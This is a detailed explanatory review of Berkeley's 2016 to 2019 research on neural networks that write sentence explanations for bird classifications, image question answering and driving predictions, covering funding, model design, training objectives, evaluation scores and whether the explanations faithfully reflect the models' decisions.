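# Natural-language explanations of model decisions in Berkeley computer vision research, 2016 to 2019

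## What the Berkeley group set out to explain

Between 2016 and 2019, computer vision researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and partners in Germany and the Netherlands built neural networks that gave a written reason for each output. One system named the species of a bird in a photograph and wrote a sentence on why the name fitted the picture. Another answered questions about images, such as whether a meal was healthy, and gave a reason for each answer. A third predicted from dashboard video how a car would speed up, slow down or turn, and wrote out why. All three systems composed their sentences word by word, having learned from sentences that people had written.

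Programs that explain themselves existed long before the Berkeley research. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, gives the usual history. Early systems, including those for medical diagnosis in the 1970s, drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, and a trace of the inference steps became the raw material for an explanation. Later programs for teaching and for military simulators mostly filled in sentence templates. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, these approaches did not serve users well, because a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to make anything clear to them. They also write that the systems worked poorly in the real world. Still, a trace did consist of the steps that had produced the answer.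 A deep neural network has no readable steps to list, so the Berkeley researchers trained another network to write a sentence about its decision.

### The people and the funding

Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley group, and Zeynep Akata co-wrote all four of the central papers. Akata was at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken in 2016 and at the University of Amsterdam by 2018. Lisa Anne Hendricks of Berkeley was first author of the earliest paper, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), and of a sequel, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which checks each phrase of a bird explanation against the image. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) covers answering questions about images. Park and Hendricks wrote it with colleagues including Bernt Schiele of the Max Planck Institute,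 Anna Rohrbach, who held posts at both Berkeley and the institute, and Marcus Rohrbach, who had by then moved from Berkeley to Facebook AI Research.

The driving work began separately, with a 2017 paper by Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, also at Berkeley, on which parts of the road scene a steering network used. Darrell, Akata and Anna Rohrbach then joined them for *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), which added explanations in sentences.

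Much of the money came from the US military. The 2016 bird paper acknowledges support from DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, a Defense Department university research award and the National Science Foundation, among others. DARPA's programme on explainable AI did not yet exist. When the agency published its call for that programme in August 2016, it cited the bird paper as one of several promising directions but warned that none was a complete solution. DARPA accurately described the idea as training a second deep network to generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features that the original network used. Most of the later problems arose because those features were not explicitly identified.

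The day after the call came out, Gunning (2016) briefed applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, telling them to expect roughly 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. The programme began in May 2017, was to run for four years and had eleven such teams. Berkeley led one of them, called "Deeply Explainable AI", with Darrell as principal investigator and Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the company Kitware as partners. The driving paper and the 2018 bird paper both acknowledge the programme's support, and the driving paper also acknowledges Berkeley DeepDrive. The question-answering work is linked to the programme less directly. Gunning and Aha cite it as the Berkeley team's example of explanation after the fact, and XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, a page in the online catalogue of the programme's toolkit, lists the datasets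 from that work.

The programme's explanations were meant to help an "end user", such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to follow up. The evaluation plan that Gunning presented has five headings, all concerned with that user: user satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, task performance, trust, and (for extra credit) the ability to correct errors. None directly compares the explanation with the computation behind the output, although one item under "mental model", whether the user can predict what the system will do next, would tend to expose a badly wrong explanation.

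### How the networks see and write

A convolutional neural network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point, and slides small filters across this grid. Each filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds the results. After a simple adjustment, this sum is the filter's activation at that spot. A high activation means that the patch resembles the pattern the filter has come to respond to. Each later layer applies its own filters to the activations of the layer before, so it can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

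A layer near the end of the network outputs a list of numbers that researchers call features. The bird classifier turned a photograph into 8,192 of them. The driving network kept the layout of the scene by dividing each frame into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, with 64 numbers for each region. Training sets the filter weights, and nobody decides in advance what any one number should stand for. Some numbers may track something we have a name for, like a red eye, while others may track a mixture with no name.

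In all these systems, the explanation generator, the network that writes the sentence, was an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The generator begins with a start-of-sentence marker. At every step it takes in the previous word, its running summary and information about the image, and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It picks a word using those probabilities, feeds that word back in and repeats until it produces an end marker. After "this is a black bird with a red", "eye" might get a high probability, "crown" a lower one and "because" almost none.

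To train such a network, researchers show it an image with a sentence that a person wrote and adjust the weights to make each next word of that sentence more probable. For the bird system the quantity to raise is

$$\sum_{t} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_0, \dots, w_t, I, C)$$

where the $w$'s are the words of the human sentence, $I$ is the image and $C$ is the species. (The bird system had a second training signal as well, which rewarded sentences that fit one species better than others.) The classifier supplies the image features and, once training is over, the species label. But the sum contains no term for how the classifier got from those features to that label. The generator can lean on quite different features from the ones that settled the classification and do equally well.

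The question-answering and driving systems had one more part, an attention map. This is a set of weights over the image regions, and the weights add up to one. If $x_i$ is the list of features for region $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight, the network passes on only the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

If a traffic light has a weight of 0.8 and a patch of sky has a weight of 0.01, the light's features dominate the sum and the sky's contribute almost nothing. The network computes new weights for each image, and researchers can draw them over the picture as a heat map. The map does not necessarily show the network's reasons. Kim and colleagues cautioned that a region inside the attended area can affect the output but may not have done so, because later layers may not use its features.

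### Scoring a sentence against human sentences

Researchers usually grade a generated sentence by comparing it with one or more sentences that people wrote for the same image. These reference-based scores include BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, and most count shared words and phrases.

Suppose a person explained a stop with "because the light ahead is red", and the network wrote "because the light ahead is green". BLEU-4, a common version of BLEU, checks runs of one to four words. Of the network's six single words, five appear in the reference. So do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three runs of four. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

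$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76$$

Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and would report 76, which is very high. (BLEU also penalises sentences shorter than the reference, but here the lengths are equal.) If the network had instead written "it stopped for a traffic signal", the sentence would be true but would score zero because it shares no word with the reference.

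The other measures partly fix this. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms. CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset, so in a collection of bird sentences "red eye" counts for more than "this bird has". Having several references per image also helps, because one may use the network's wording. Park and colleagues used five such measures and also asked human judges to compare the sentences, because automatic scores do not always match what people prefer.

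The people who wrote the reference sentences saw the picture or video but had no access to the network, a limitation that more references cannot fix. A high score therefore means that the network wrote roughly what an observer would have written. Kim and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own data: their annotators could only watch the human drivers whose behaviour they were explaining, and nobody can supply a reference sentence for what the controller itself computed.

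### Justification, introspection and rationalization

Hendricks and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2016 by limiting what they claimed. They separated "introspection" systems, which explain how a model arrives at its output, from justification systems, which explain how the visible evidence is compatible with the output. In their example of a western grebe, a North American water bird, an introspection system might give the explanation "because filter 2 has a high activation", while a justification system would give "because it has red eyes". They chose justification because it may be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision.

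A justification, then, is a sentence saying why the visible evidence fits an output, with no claim about how the model reached that output. Usefulness to non-experts is a fair reason to prefer justifications, since hardly anyone could do anything with a remark about filter 2. But the two grebe sentences differ in vocabulary as well as subject, since the one about the network uses engineering terms and the one about the bird uses ordinary words. A sentence about the network can also use ordinary words. For example, a birdwatcher can understand "The classifier relied on the red eye and would have given another name without it." The 2016 paper does not discuss sentences of that sort, though its conclusion anticipates models that might begin to explain the internal mechanism.

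The paper's wording is also inconsistent in places. According to the introduction, classifiers cannot provide a consistent justification of "why it made a certain prediction", but explaining that would be introspection by the paper's own definition. The generated explanations have the form "This is a western grebe because ...", and most readers will take "because" to introduce the cause of the classification.

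Two years later, Kim and colleagues divided explanations differently. They contrasted introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state, with rationalizations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. In their experiments, both kinds are written in the same plain English style ("because the light is red"), and both generators receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. In the introspective versions, the generator either reuses the controller's attention map or learns to match it with a map of its own, while the rationalizing generator can attend to any part of the image.

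The Berkeley group wanted introspective explanations for practical reasons. They argued that a rationalization may help passengers accept a self-driving car, but is less useful to someone who wants to anticipate what the car will do or communicate with it about what it should do. These are good reasons to want an explanation tied to the controller's internal state, but they do not establish that matching attention maps produces one. "Introspective explanation" is best read as the name of a design, and experiments are needed to determine whether a sentence produced by that design reports what caused the car's behavior.

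In the 2018 sequel to the bird paper, Hendricks and colleagues say they aim to generate "rationalizations", in contrast to introspective explanations of a network's intermediate activations. The group had called much the same output a justification in 2016. The driving paper's terms are also confusing, because it calls its text generator a "justifier" even in the introspective versions.

### Faithful and plausible

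Later writers on explanation draw a distinction that applies to all of these, between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing or correct the explanation seems to a person, whatever produced the output. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis from Hamburg on models of this family, takes both definitions from earlier work on explaining language models. He warns that, in the extreme case, an explanation can be convincing while describing factors that played no part in the prediction. He considers this especially dangerous in law and medicine, where someone may act on the stated reason.

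If nearly all the western grebes in the training photographs were on open water, the classifier could come to depend on the water to identify them. It would then correctly name a grebe in a new photograph of a lake. The generator, which receives this name and has learned from human sentences that western grebes have red eyes, could write "because it has red eyes". This would be true of the image, and an expert would accept it as a good reason for the identification. It would still be unfaithful as an account of the classifier, because the eyes had no effect on the result.

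This grebe classifier is invented, but the generator's designers acknowledged the weakness it illustrates. Hendricks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if an attribute appears often enough within a class, a system may learn to mention it without using the image.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. "Because there is water behind it" would be a faithful explanation from the imagined classifier, but birdwatchers would rate it poorly. Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between, with a classifier that uses the eye a little and the water a lot, so Ambsdorf follows earlier authors in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Finding out the degree requires changing the image, for example by recolouring the eye or replacing the water with sand, and checking whether the classifier still predicts "western grebe". The sentence and the original photograph are not enough to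 determine it.

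## Explaining bird classifications in a sentence

An accurate caption of a bird photograph may not explain why the bird was classified as one species rather than another. An ordinary captioning system might describe a western grebe as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", but Hendricks and colleagues point out that this caption would also fit a Laysan albatross. They therefore require an explanation to be image relevant, mentioning only what the photograph shows, and class-discriminative, fitting the named species better than similar ones.

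Under these requirements, an explanation has to draw on both the photograph and the species, which makes it harder to produce than a description or a definition. A description, like the caption about the bird in the water, depends only on the photograph. A definition depends only on the species, so it is the same for every western grebe, even one with its head turned away from the camera. For their grebe, the researchers wanted a sentence that mentioned the long white neck, the pointy yellow beak and the red eye, because the red eye helps to rule out the albatross.

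Neither requirement concerns the classifier: anyone with the photograph and a field guide could check both.

### Training sentences that were not explanations

The photographs came from Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. A separate project, which also involved Akata and Schiele, had added five sentences for each image. The writers described what the bird looked like but were not asked to explain why it belonged to its species. They were not bird experts, according to Hendricks's doctoral thesis, *Visual Understanding through Natural Language* (2019).

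The sentences therefore vary a good deal in how much they help identify a bird. Although the bronzed cowbird has striking red eyes, some people who described one didn't mention them. But one sentence about a red-winged blackbird mentions a small red and yellow patch on the wing, and a network that read only the text gave the correct species a score of 0.99.

Researchers in this area more often used lists of attributes that experts had compiled for each species. Hendricks and colleagues objected that such lists are expensive, need revising whenever a new species is added, and contain terms like "spatulate bill shape" that mean little to most people. Ordinary descriptions are much easier to get. The XAITK toolkit's entry for this model, *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, therefore recommends it for any collection of closely related classes that comes with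 descriptions. The disadvantage of using descriptions is that the generator had no example explanations to learn from.

### From photograph to sentence

An earlier team that included Darrell built the classifier, which names the right species for 84% of photographs. It builds on VGG, a widely used image network, but replaces the last layers with a record of which filters respond together. A full table of filter pairs would take too much memory, so the classifier approximates it with 8,192 numbers. The final layer turns those numbers into a score for each of the 200 species, and the classifier names the species with the highest score. The explanation generator receives the 8,192 numbers and the name.

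Two stacked LSTMs then generate the sentence. The lower one takes in the previous word and passes its output to the upper one, which combines it with the image features and a numerical code for the species to compute the probabilities for the next word.

Hendricks and colleagues tried several ways of coding the species. The method that worked best was to train an LSTM to write sentences about bird photographs, then average its internal state over the sentences for each species. The code for "painted bunting" therefore summarizes the kind of thing people wrote about painted buntings. The researchers included the code because it can settle ambiguities. If the image features leave it unclear whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow, the species makes one of them more likely. But the code also lets the generator mention a typical feature based on the species name alone.

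The word "because" comes from a template. In the published examples, the system prints "This is a Kentucky warbler because", and the network generates only the part that follows, such as "a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and a black crown". The network learned to describe birds, and the system would put "because" in front of any description the network produced.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

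The training objective has two parts. The first, the relevance loss $L_R$, is the negative log-probability of each human sentence given the image $I$ and the species $C$, averaged over a training batch. Lowering it makes the human sentences more probable. The paper's equation omits the minus sign, although the researchers minimise this loss. The loss gives "red eye" no more importance than "this bird has", so a generator can do fairly well with phrases that suit dozens of species.

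To encourage more specific sentences, Hendricks and colleagues trained another network, a sentence classifier, to guess the species from text alone. They trained it on the human sentences and then left its weights fixed. The reward for a generated sentence $\tilde{w}$ is the probability that this classifier gives to the correct species:

$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

A sentence that could describe fifty species earns very little, while one that points clearly to the bronzed cowbird earns a lot. The sentence classifier has nothing but the words to go on, so the words have to carry whatever identifies the bird. (Some later methods for describing the inside of a network also score a sentence by how much a second model can recover from it.)

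$C$ is the true species according to the dataset, whatever the image classifier predicted. If the classifier mistook a grebe for an albatross during training, the reward would still favour sentences that suggest a grebe. Each training example in the paper consists of a photograph, its true species and a human sentence. Training the generator requires the classifier's image features but not its predictions.

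The full objective combines the two parts:

$$L_R - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w} \sim p(w \mid I, C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The second term is the average reward over all the sentences the generator might produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the relevance loss. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$.

Networks learn by gradients, which means working out how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. That is awkward here because drawing a word is a jump. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the drawn sentence exactly as it was or replaces it with a different one, so the reward of a particular sentence has no useful gradient. REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992, gets round this by adjusting how probable each sentence is. Write the average reward as a sum over possible sentences $s$, and remember that $R_D(s)$ does not depend on the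 generator's weights $W$:

$$\nabla_W \sum_s p(s) R_D(s) = \sum_s R_D(s)\, \nabla_W p(s)$$

By the chain rule, $\nabla_W \log p(s) = \nabla_W p(s) / p(s)$, so $\nabla_W p(s)$ can be replaced by $p(s) \nabla_W \log p(s)$:

$$\sum_s p(s)\, R_D(s)\, \nabla_W \log p(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\, \nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The result is again an average over the generator's own sentences. There are too many possible sentences to add up, so the researchers estimate the average from one sentence drawn from the generator. Each training step then makes the human-written sentence more probable, and makes the drawn sentence more probable in proportion to its reward.

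Suppose that, for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, the generator can write only two sentences. Sentence A, "this is a black bird with a pointy beak", has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 0.1. Sentence B, "this is a black bird with a red eye", has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.6. The expected reward is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20.$$

Suppose also that the generator gives each sentence an adjustable score and converts the two scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient for each score is the sentence's probability times its reward minus the expected reward, or $0.8 \times (0.1 - 0.2) = -0.08$ for A and $0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = +0.08$ for B. One step of size 1 raises the probability of B from 0.20 to about 0.23 and the expected reward to about 0.21.

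Individual draws are much noisier than that average. The generator draws A four times out of five, and because A's reward is above zero, each of those steps makes A slightly more probable. It draws B only one time in five, but that step changes the scores 24 times as much, so the probabilities shift towards B over many draws.

The sentence classifier never receives the photograph. If the cowbird in the example had its eyes closed, "with a red eye" would still get 0.6, because the phrase would still suggest the right species. Only the relevance loss trains the generator to describe what is visible, and it does so indirectly, using sentences people wrote about similar images. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) later acknowledged that class relevance and image relevance often conflict.

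### How the five versions scored

The researchers trained five versions of the generator to find out what the image, the species code and the reward each contributed. They used METEOR and CIDEr to compare the generated sentences with the human sentences for the same photograph. They also measured class relevance in two ways. Class similarity is the CIDEr score of a sentence against all the human sentences for its species. Class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ordered by how closely their human sentences match the generated one. A rank of 1 means that the sentence resembles descriptions of its own species more than those of any other.

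Finally, two experienced bird watchers looked at 91 randomly chosen images and ranked the five sentences for each from best explanation (1) to worst (5).

| Version | Image | Species | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (lower is better) | Mean expert rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
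| Description | yes | no | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Explanation (full model) | yes | yes | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model is best in every column. Most of the gain in CIDEr comes from the reward. Adding only the species to the description model raises its score from 42.0 to 44.7, while adding only the reward raises it to 51.9. This is a little surprising, since the reward was not designed to make sentences resemble the human ones for a particular photograph. Part of the reason may be that CIDEr gives extra weight to rare phrases, which are also the ones that identify a species.

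The full model's advantage with the bird watchers is much less certain. Each ranking uses the numbers 1 to 5 once, so the five versions' averages must have a mean of 3, and they all lie between 2.78 and 3.22. If both bird watchers ranked all 91 sets, and did so at random, the gap between any two versions' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The full model's lead of 0.14 over the definition model could easily be chance. Its lead of 0.33 over the description model is about twice the standard deviation, which is somewhat better evidence.

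The bird watchers also ranked the explanation-discriminative version last, although it came second on both METEOR and CIDEr. In the text of their March 2016 preprint, Hendricks and colleagues said the bird watchers ranked the description model second, but the definition model was second in their table. They corrected the text in the published version.

That version also added a test with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs it referred to. Hendricks says in her thesis that the two photographs showed similar species. The researchers tested 200 images and counted an image as correctly identified if at least four of the five workers chose it. Workers identified 56% of the images from the full model's sentences and 52% from the description model's. Random guessing would succeed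 about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence were useful. But the difference between them is only eight images, which could be due to chance.

### How much the image mattered

The definition model receives only the species, not the photograph. Yet its sentences matched the human sentences for individual photographs slightly better than those of the description model, which does receive the photograph, and the bird watchers liked them nearly as much as the full model's. These results are worrying because they show that a model can produce a respectable "explanation" of a picture from the species alone.

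In the published version, Hendricks and colleagues report an even stronger result of this kind from a definition model trained with the reward, still without the image. It scored 28.6 on METEOR, 51.7 on CIDEr, 48.8 on class similarity and 15.5 on class rank. On both measures of class relevance, it beat every version in the table except the full model. On CIDEr, it came within 0.2 points of the explanation-discriminative version, which has the image and the reward but no species. Adding the image to a generator that already had the species and the reward improved METEOR by 0.6 points and CIDEr by 5 points.

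The sample sentences give a similar impression. The paper compares all five versions on seven photographs. For three of them (a white-necked raven, a northern flicker and a yellow-breasted chat), the explanation-label version generated exactly the same sentence as the definition model, which does not see the photograph.

Birds of one species look alike, which partly explains this. If nearly every northern flicker has a speckled belly, "a speckled belly" is usually a correct guess. The image also clearly affects some of the full model's sentences. The definition model describes every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head. For two downy woodpeckers, one with the spot and one without, the full model included the spot only for the bird that had it. For the raven, it included the white nape that distinguishes the species, while the definition model included only a black beak and black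 eye rings. The researchers selected these examples, and the paper does not count how often the full model adapts its sentences to the image.

### Sentences easier to classify than human ones

The sentence classifier identified the species from only 22% of human sentences not used in training, though guessing among 200 species would give about 0.5%. The researchers suggest as a reason that many human sentences contain nothing distinctive. The classifier identified the species from 22.32% of the description model's sentences and 59.13% of the full model's.

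The favourable interpretation is that the reward worked as intended. People describing a bronzed cowbird sometimes forget to mention its red eyes, and a generator that learns to mention them will write sentences from which the species is easier to identify. But the full model also receives the species as an input and earns a reward when the sentence classifier can recover it from the sentence. The model could raise its score by using any phrases the classifier associates with a species, even if they describe features that are not in the photograph or that a bird watcher would not care about. Hendricks and colleagues recognised that the comparison was unfair to versions trained without the reward, so they relied on class similarity and class rank instead.

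In her thesis, Hendricks reports accuracies on the original sentence classifier of 54.38% for the full model and 14.74% for the description model, somewhat lower than the 2016 figures but with a similar gap. She then trained a second classifier that was not used to train the generators. On this classifier, the full model scored 65.6% and the description model 63.6%, so the gap shrank from about 40 points to 2. The second classifier also receives parts of the image, which could identify many birds regardless of the sentence, so the small gap does not prove that the two models' sentences were about equally informative. Together with the modest result from Mechanical Turk, though, it suggests that the full model's sentences were only a little more informative than the description model's, except to the classifier used in training.

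### Giving the generator the wrong species

In the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues also changed the species name while keeping the photograph the same. They took one image each of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and generated a sentence for each image under all three names. The male painted bunting has a blue head, a green back and red underparts.

The generator's sentences for the oriole and the swallow both included colours that were not in the photographs when it was given the label "painted bunting". The researchers concluded that this label pushes the generator towards certain colour words. They also saw some influence of the image, because the oriole's sentence mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the bird's yellow-orange. But that sentence, about "a colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat", also appears word for word under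 one of the other two photographs, which shows a different bird, so it is hard to attribute the wording to the oriole's colouring.

The experiment found that the species name alone could put a false feature into the sentence. Three photographs are too few to show how common this is, and the paper describes painted buntings as a case in which the label carries especially strong information. When the generator was given the other species names, its sentences seem to follow the photographs more closely. Still, this is the only experiment in the paper that changes an input to the generator and records the effect on the explanation.

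The published version omits this test and instead examines photographs that the classifier got wrong. The classifier labelled a Laysan albatross as a cactus wren, and the generator described "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". For another albatross, correctly classified, the generator described a white head and breast and a long hooked bill. The classifier also labelled an Acadian flycatcher as an orange-crowned warbler, and the generator described a small yellow bird with a grey head. For a correctly classified flycatcher, it described a grey bird with a white belly.

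Hendricks and colleagues observe that the sentences for these mistakes often mention features that the image shares with the wrongly predicted species. They hoped that explanations would help people understand a network's errors, and a shared feature might be what misled the classifier. The generator might equally have picked out that feature only after receiving the wrong name. A user who read about the brown and white spotted bird would see a fluent reason for calling it a cactus wren and no sign that the label was wrong.

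The researchers calculated the main automatic scores only for images that the classifier had named correctly, because they were unsure whether a good sentence about a misclassified bird should match the true species or the predicted one. They add that the same trends hold across all images. A sentence meant to describe the bird should fit the true species, but one meant to explain the classifier's output has to account for the prediction, even when it is wrong.

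### What the generator received from the classifier

The generator took its image features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, the same 8,192 numbers that produced the species scores. Any visual information the classifier had lost by that layer was therefore also unavailable to the generator. A captioning system with its own image network would be less closely connected to the classifier.

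But the classifier makes its decision in the final layer, where it weighs those numbers for each species. From that layer, the generator receives only the name of the winning species, not the weights or the other species' scores. If a western grebe had narrowly beaten a similar species, the explanation could not show this, because the generator receives the same label for a narrow win as for an easy one.

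Suppose the final layer were replaced with one that relies on other features among the 8,192 but gives every photograph the same name as before. The reasons for the classifications would change, but the generator's inputs would stay the same, and so would the probability of every sentence it could write. Hendricks notes a related practical advantage in her thesis, which is that the system would work with any off-the-shelf classifier of this sort.

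Training did not reward the generator for reporting which features had raised a species' score, or what would have changed the result, and it could even discourage a correct report. If the classifier had identified a grebe by the water around it, the relevance loss would make a sentence saying so less probable, because it would be unlike the training sentences, which described birds.

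## Answering questions about images with a reason and a highlighted region

The bird generator learned from descriptions because nobody had collected reasons, so the Berkeley group asked people to write reasons for their next system. Its task was visual question answering (VQA), in which a network is given a photograph and a question in ordinary English and picks an answer. In *Attentive Explanations* (2016), Park, Hendricks and colleagues built a VQA network that also wrote a reason for each answer and highlighted parts of the photograph. By the time they published the work as *Multimodal Explanations* in 2018, they had collected more data, changed how people marked the evidence and become more cautious about what the highlighted region meant.

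The researchers did not expect captions to work as training data this time. One photograph in their data is captioned "A man on a snowboard is on a ramp." Asked whether the person is swimming, a human annotator answered no because "the guy is nowhere near water". That is a good reason, but few people would include it in a caption.

### Collecting reasons from people

The question-answering dataset, VQA-X, builds on an existing collection with three questions for each of about 200,000 photographs. Many of those questions, such as "What color is the banana?", leave almost nothing to explain. Park and colleagues therefore looked for questions that, by earlier estimates, a person would have to be at least nine years old to answer. The published dataset has 32,886 question-answer pairs on 28,180 photographs, with 41,817 explanations that average between eight and nine words. Each validation or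 test pair has three explanations, and most training pairs have one.

The activity dataset, ACT-X, has 18,030 images of 397 activities, taken from YouTube videos. Annotators wrote three explanations for each image, 54,090 in all, by completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. One annotator could tell that a man was juggling because "he has two balls in his hands while two are in the air".

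In both datasets, annotators received the correct answer and wrote a reason for it, without seeing a network's answer. The data therefore contain only reasons for correct answers. When a network answers incorrectly, a generator trained on these data has to write the same kind of reason for the wrong answer.

VQA-X also includes 6,800 pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. The researchers included the pairs to expose generators that memorise reasons. In one example from Park and colleagues, the question is "Is the water calm?" Their system answered no for one photograph "because there are waves and foam", and yes for the other because there were no waves and the sun's reflection was visible. A generator that had memorised a single reason for questions about calm water would get one of the two photographs wrong.

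The pairs are a weaker check than they seem, because the generator receives the answer as well as the question. It could learn to write about waves when the answer is "no" and about their absence when the answer is "yes", and both sentences would fit the photographs even if the generator didn't use them. The bird researchers' definition model could reveal this problem because it received the species but no image. The 2018 paper has no equivalent, since every version in it receives the image.

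Comparing two photographs with the same question and answer is a better test. The system in the 2016 preprint answered "baseball" to "What sport is this?" for two photographs. Its explanation mentioned a player holding a bat for one and a player swinging a bat for the other. Only the images can account for that difference, although Park and colleagues chose the examples and did not count how often this happened.

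### Marking the evidence

Park and colleagues also showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs, each with either a question and its correct answer or the activity pictured, and asked them to outline the objects or regions that best justified that answer or activity. They collected 6,000 of these annotations for each dataset, with three for each image.

Other researchers had instead given people a blurred photograph and recorded which parts they sharpened to answer a question. Park and colleagues objected that this method, like eye tracking, also records irrelevant regions that people look at while searching. Someone asked for a restaurant's name, for example, may look at several other buildings before finding the restaurant. Park and colleagues' own annotators saw the whole picture and outlined only what supported the answer.

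The outlines served only for evaluation. During training, the network received human sentences and correct answers but no information about where to point.

### From the question to the sentence

The system works in two stages, an answering model followed by an explanation generator, and each has its own attention map.

The answering model uses ResNet-152, an image network, to divide the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of regions, each described by 2,048 numbers. An LSTM turns the question into another list of numbers. For each region, the model multiplies each of the region's numbers by the corresponding number for the question, and it uses the results to compute its attention map, the answering map.

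The model then combines the weighted sum of features with the question again and picks one of 3,000 common answers. In activity recognition there is no question, and the model picks one of the 397 activities.

The explanation generator receives the question, the image and the chosen answer, which is converted into a list of numbers. In one example from Park and colleagues, the question is "Can these people arrest someone?", the answer is "yes" and the human reason is "they are Vancouver police". To write that reason, a network needs all three inputs: the question about arrests, the "yes", and the photograph, which shows a police banner on the motorcycles.

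From these inputs the generator computes a new attention map, the explanation map, in which the answer helps to set the weights. Suppose a photograph shows a hot dog beside a salad, and that each region has just two numbers, one for fast food and one for vegetables. The hot dog has (3, 0) and the salad (0, 3). If the answer to "Is this a healthy meal?" is no, let its code be (1, 0.2). Multiplying number by number and adding gives the hot dog a score of 3 and the salad a score of 0.6. A softmax turns these scores into weights:

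$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0.6}} \approx 0.92, \qquad \frac{e^{0.6}}{e^{3}+e^{0.6}} \approx 0.08$$

If the answer is yes, with the code (0.2, 1), the weights swap and the salad gets 0.92, even though the photograph is the same. The real network uses many more numbers, which don't have such clear meanings, and passes them through more layers, but the answer influences its explanation map in the same way.

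The generator then combines the highlighted features with the question and the answer:

$$f^X = \Big(W_{10}\sum_i \alpha^X_i x_i + b_{10}\Big) \odot \big(W_{11}\, q + b_{11}\big) \odot a$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector for region $i$, $\alpha^X_i$ is the region's weight in the explanation map, and $q$ and $a$ encode the question and answer. The $W$'s and $b$'s are learned, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. An LSTM receives $f^X$ at every step as it generates the sentence.

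The researchers' main example uses two real photographs and the question about healthy meals. For a photograph of a hot dog, the system answered no "because it is a hot dog with a lot of toppings" and highlighted the hot dog. For a table of food, it answered yes "because it contains a variety of vegetables on the table" and highlighted the vegetables but not the bread.

The formula for $f^X$ does not include the answering map. The generator reuses the answering model's combination of image and question, but takes it from before the model computes its map. The answering map can therefore affect the sentence only by changing the answer. If the answering model had output "no" because of a paper napkin, the generator would receive the same "no" and could still highlight the hot dog.

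### What the training data and the attention map contributed

Park and colleagues trained some versions of the system on ordinary descriptions instead of explanations, and another version without an attention map in its generator. For activities, they also tested the 2016 bird model, trained on descriptions. They first scored the generated sentences against human explanations. Then, for each of 1,000 test items per dataset that the system had answered correctly, three judges compared a generated explanation with a human one without knowing which was which. The "human" columns give the percentage of generated explanations that at least two judges rated equal to or better than the human one.

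| Version | VQA-X CIDEr | VQA-X human | ACT-X CIDEr | ACT-X human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 bird model | – | – | 12.4 | 17.4% |
| Trained on descriptions, with attention | 36.2 | 34.5% | 20.3 | 22.9% |
| Trained on explanations, no attention | 66.3 | 40.1% | 33.3 | 21.4% |
| Trained on explanations, with attention | 73.4 | 45.1% | 58.7 | 38.2% |

The CIDEr scores overstate the benefit of training on explanations because the reference sentences are also explanations. The judges' ratings are a fairer comparison, and they were also higher with training on explanations, by about 11 percentage points on VQA-X and 15 on ACT-X.

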